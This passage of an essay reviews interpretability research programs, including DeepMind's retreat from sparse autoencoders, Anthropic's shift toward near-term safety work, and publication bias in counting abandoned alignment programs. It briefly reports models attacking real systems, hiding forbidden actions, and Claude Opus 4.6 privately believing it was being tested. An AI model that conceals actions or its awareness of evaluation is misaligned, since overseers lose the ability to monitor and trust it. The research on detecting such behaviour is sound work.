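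The main competitor was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers and checks whether it passes a cutoff. It was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used one autoencoder entry couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 entries it could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

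The team gave autoencoder research lower priority, less than a year after releasing Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues stressed that no single negative result was strong evidence, and cited failures on other tasks. Suppose a method has an even chance of being useful. A useful method beats simple competitors in 40 percent of early tests, and a useless one does so in 10 percent. After one failure, the chance that the method is useful is

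*(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40 percent*

After four independent failures, it is about 16 percent. So it can be reasonable to continue after the first bad result, which makes escalation of commitment harder to identify in research than in a half-built railway.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simpler methods could match autoencoders, but the two studies were not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the researchers had wanted autoencoders to win, but that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked for a strong competitor.

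Later evidence supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested the method on artificial data whose true concepts were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts. A sponsor who tracked only how well autoencoders reproduced the data would have thought the program was doing well.

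*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, defends autoencoders by arguing that the negative results concern concepts researchers already know to look for, and that autoencoders are better at revealing unexpected ones. The DeepMind team did use them to spot accidental differences in its own data, although simpler methods might have found the same problems. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called autoencoders a valuable tool and presented a new version of them. The field as a whole therefore continued the work while the DeepMind team reduced its commitment, which is a useful hedge if that team was wrong.

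In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made a broader change, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress with practical tests.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus over the previous year to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

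The team had found complete explanations difficult, but it also had more urgent work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss signs of trouble. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and the company needed to know why. The team changed priorities partly to meet these new demands, which doesn't necessarily mean that the old program had failed. Amodei's goal could also still be met, since a team can detect problems in a model without fully explaining it.

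The team had also found a promising alternative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so a description can still be misleading. According to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring but aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

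An earlier change of direction in interpretability may have been a mistake. Researchers adopted autoencoders largely because individual neurons, the basic units of a network, seemed impossible to understand. In 2023 an Anthropic study gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project classified only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks he and others misread the evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, roughly 90 percent of the neuron responses he examined have one main function.

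He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. A practical test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

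If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers dropped neurons too early and stayed with autoencoders too long. These would be the same error, because the time spent on autoencoders could have gone to neurons. Counting abandoned programs therefore can't show whether a field gives up on approaches too soon.

### Whether alignment programs quit too early

These cases could suggest that alignment has suffered more from commitments that sponsors dropped than from ones they kept too long.

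| Commitment | Time before the change | Who decided | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 10 months | OpenAI's executives | Resignations and new priorities |
| MIRI's 2017 research | About 3 years | MIRI's leaders | Disappointing progress |
| DeepMind's autoencoders | Under a year from Gemma Scope | The research team | Simpler methods did better |
| Anthropic's full explanations | About 4 to 5 years | The research team | Slow progress and urgent safety work |

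Only Superalignment clearly fits the claim. MIRI and DeepMind changed direction after judging that their approaches weren't working well enough, which is what a funder should want. Anthropic's reasons were mixed. Nobody knows what the Superalignment team would have discovered with the promised computing power, so any estimate of the loss is a guess.

All four programs were also unusually easy to stop. Each was small and funded by one organization, and its leaders could change course without asking a parliament or a foreign partner. No treaty bound them, and no region depended on them for jobs. Their history is good evidence that a company can abandon a safety program quickly, but little evidence about whether governments would stop a €30 billion laboratory.

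Publicity also distorts the record, because closing a team or changing its direction attracts attention, while a team that carries on with a weak idea has little reason to announce it. Suppose sponsors stop 40 of 100 failing programs and continue the other 60. If the public hears about 90 percent of the stopped programs and 5 percent of the continuing ones, it will know of 36 failures that ended and 3 that did not. About 92 percent of the known failures will have ended, compared with 40 percent of all failures.

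A fairer count would start with every alignment program funded in a given year, whatever happened to it later, as Lewis did when he followed government agencies from their creation. Researchers would record each program's goals at the start, and people with no stake in the work would judge the results before learning whether the funding had continued. Private laboratories would have to disclose projects that they now describe only when they succeed or close. Researchers would also have to agree on tests like DeepMind's while a program was still new, before anyone had a reputation to defend.
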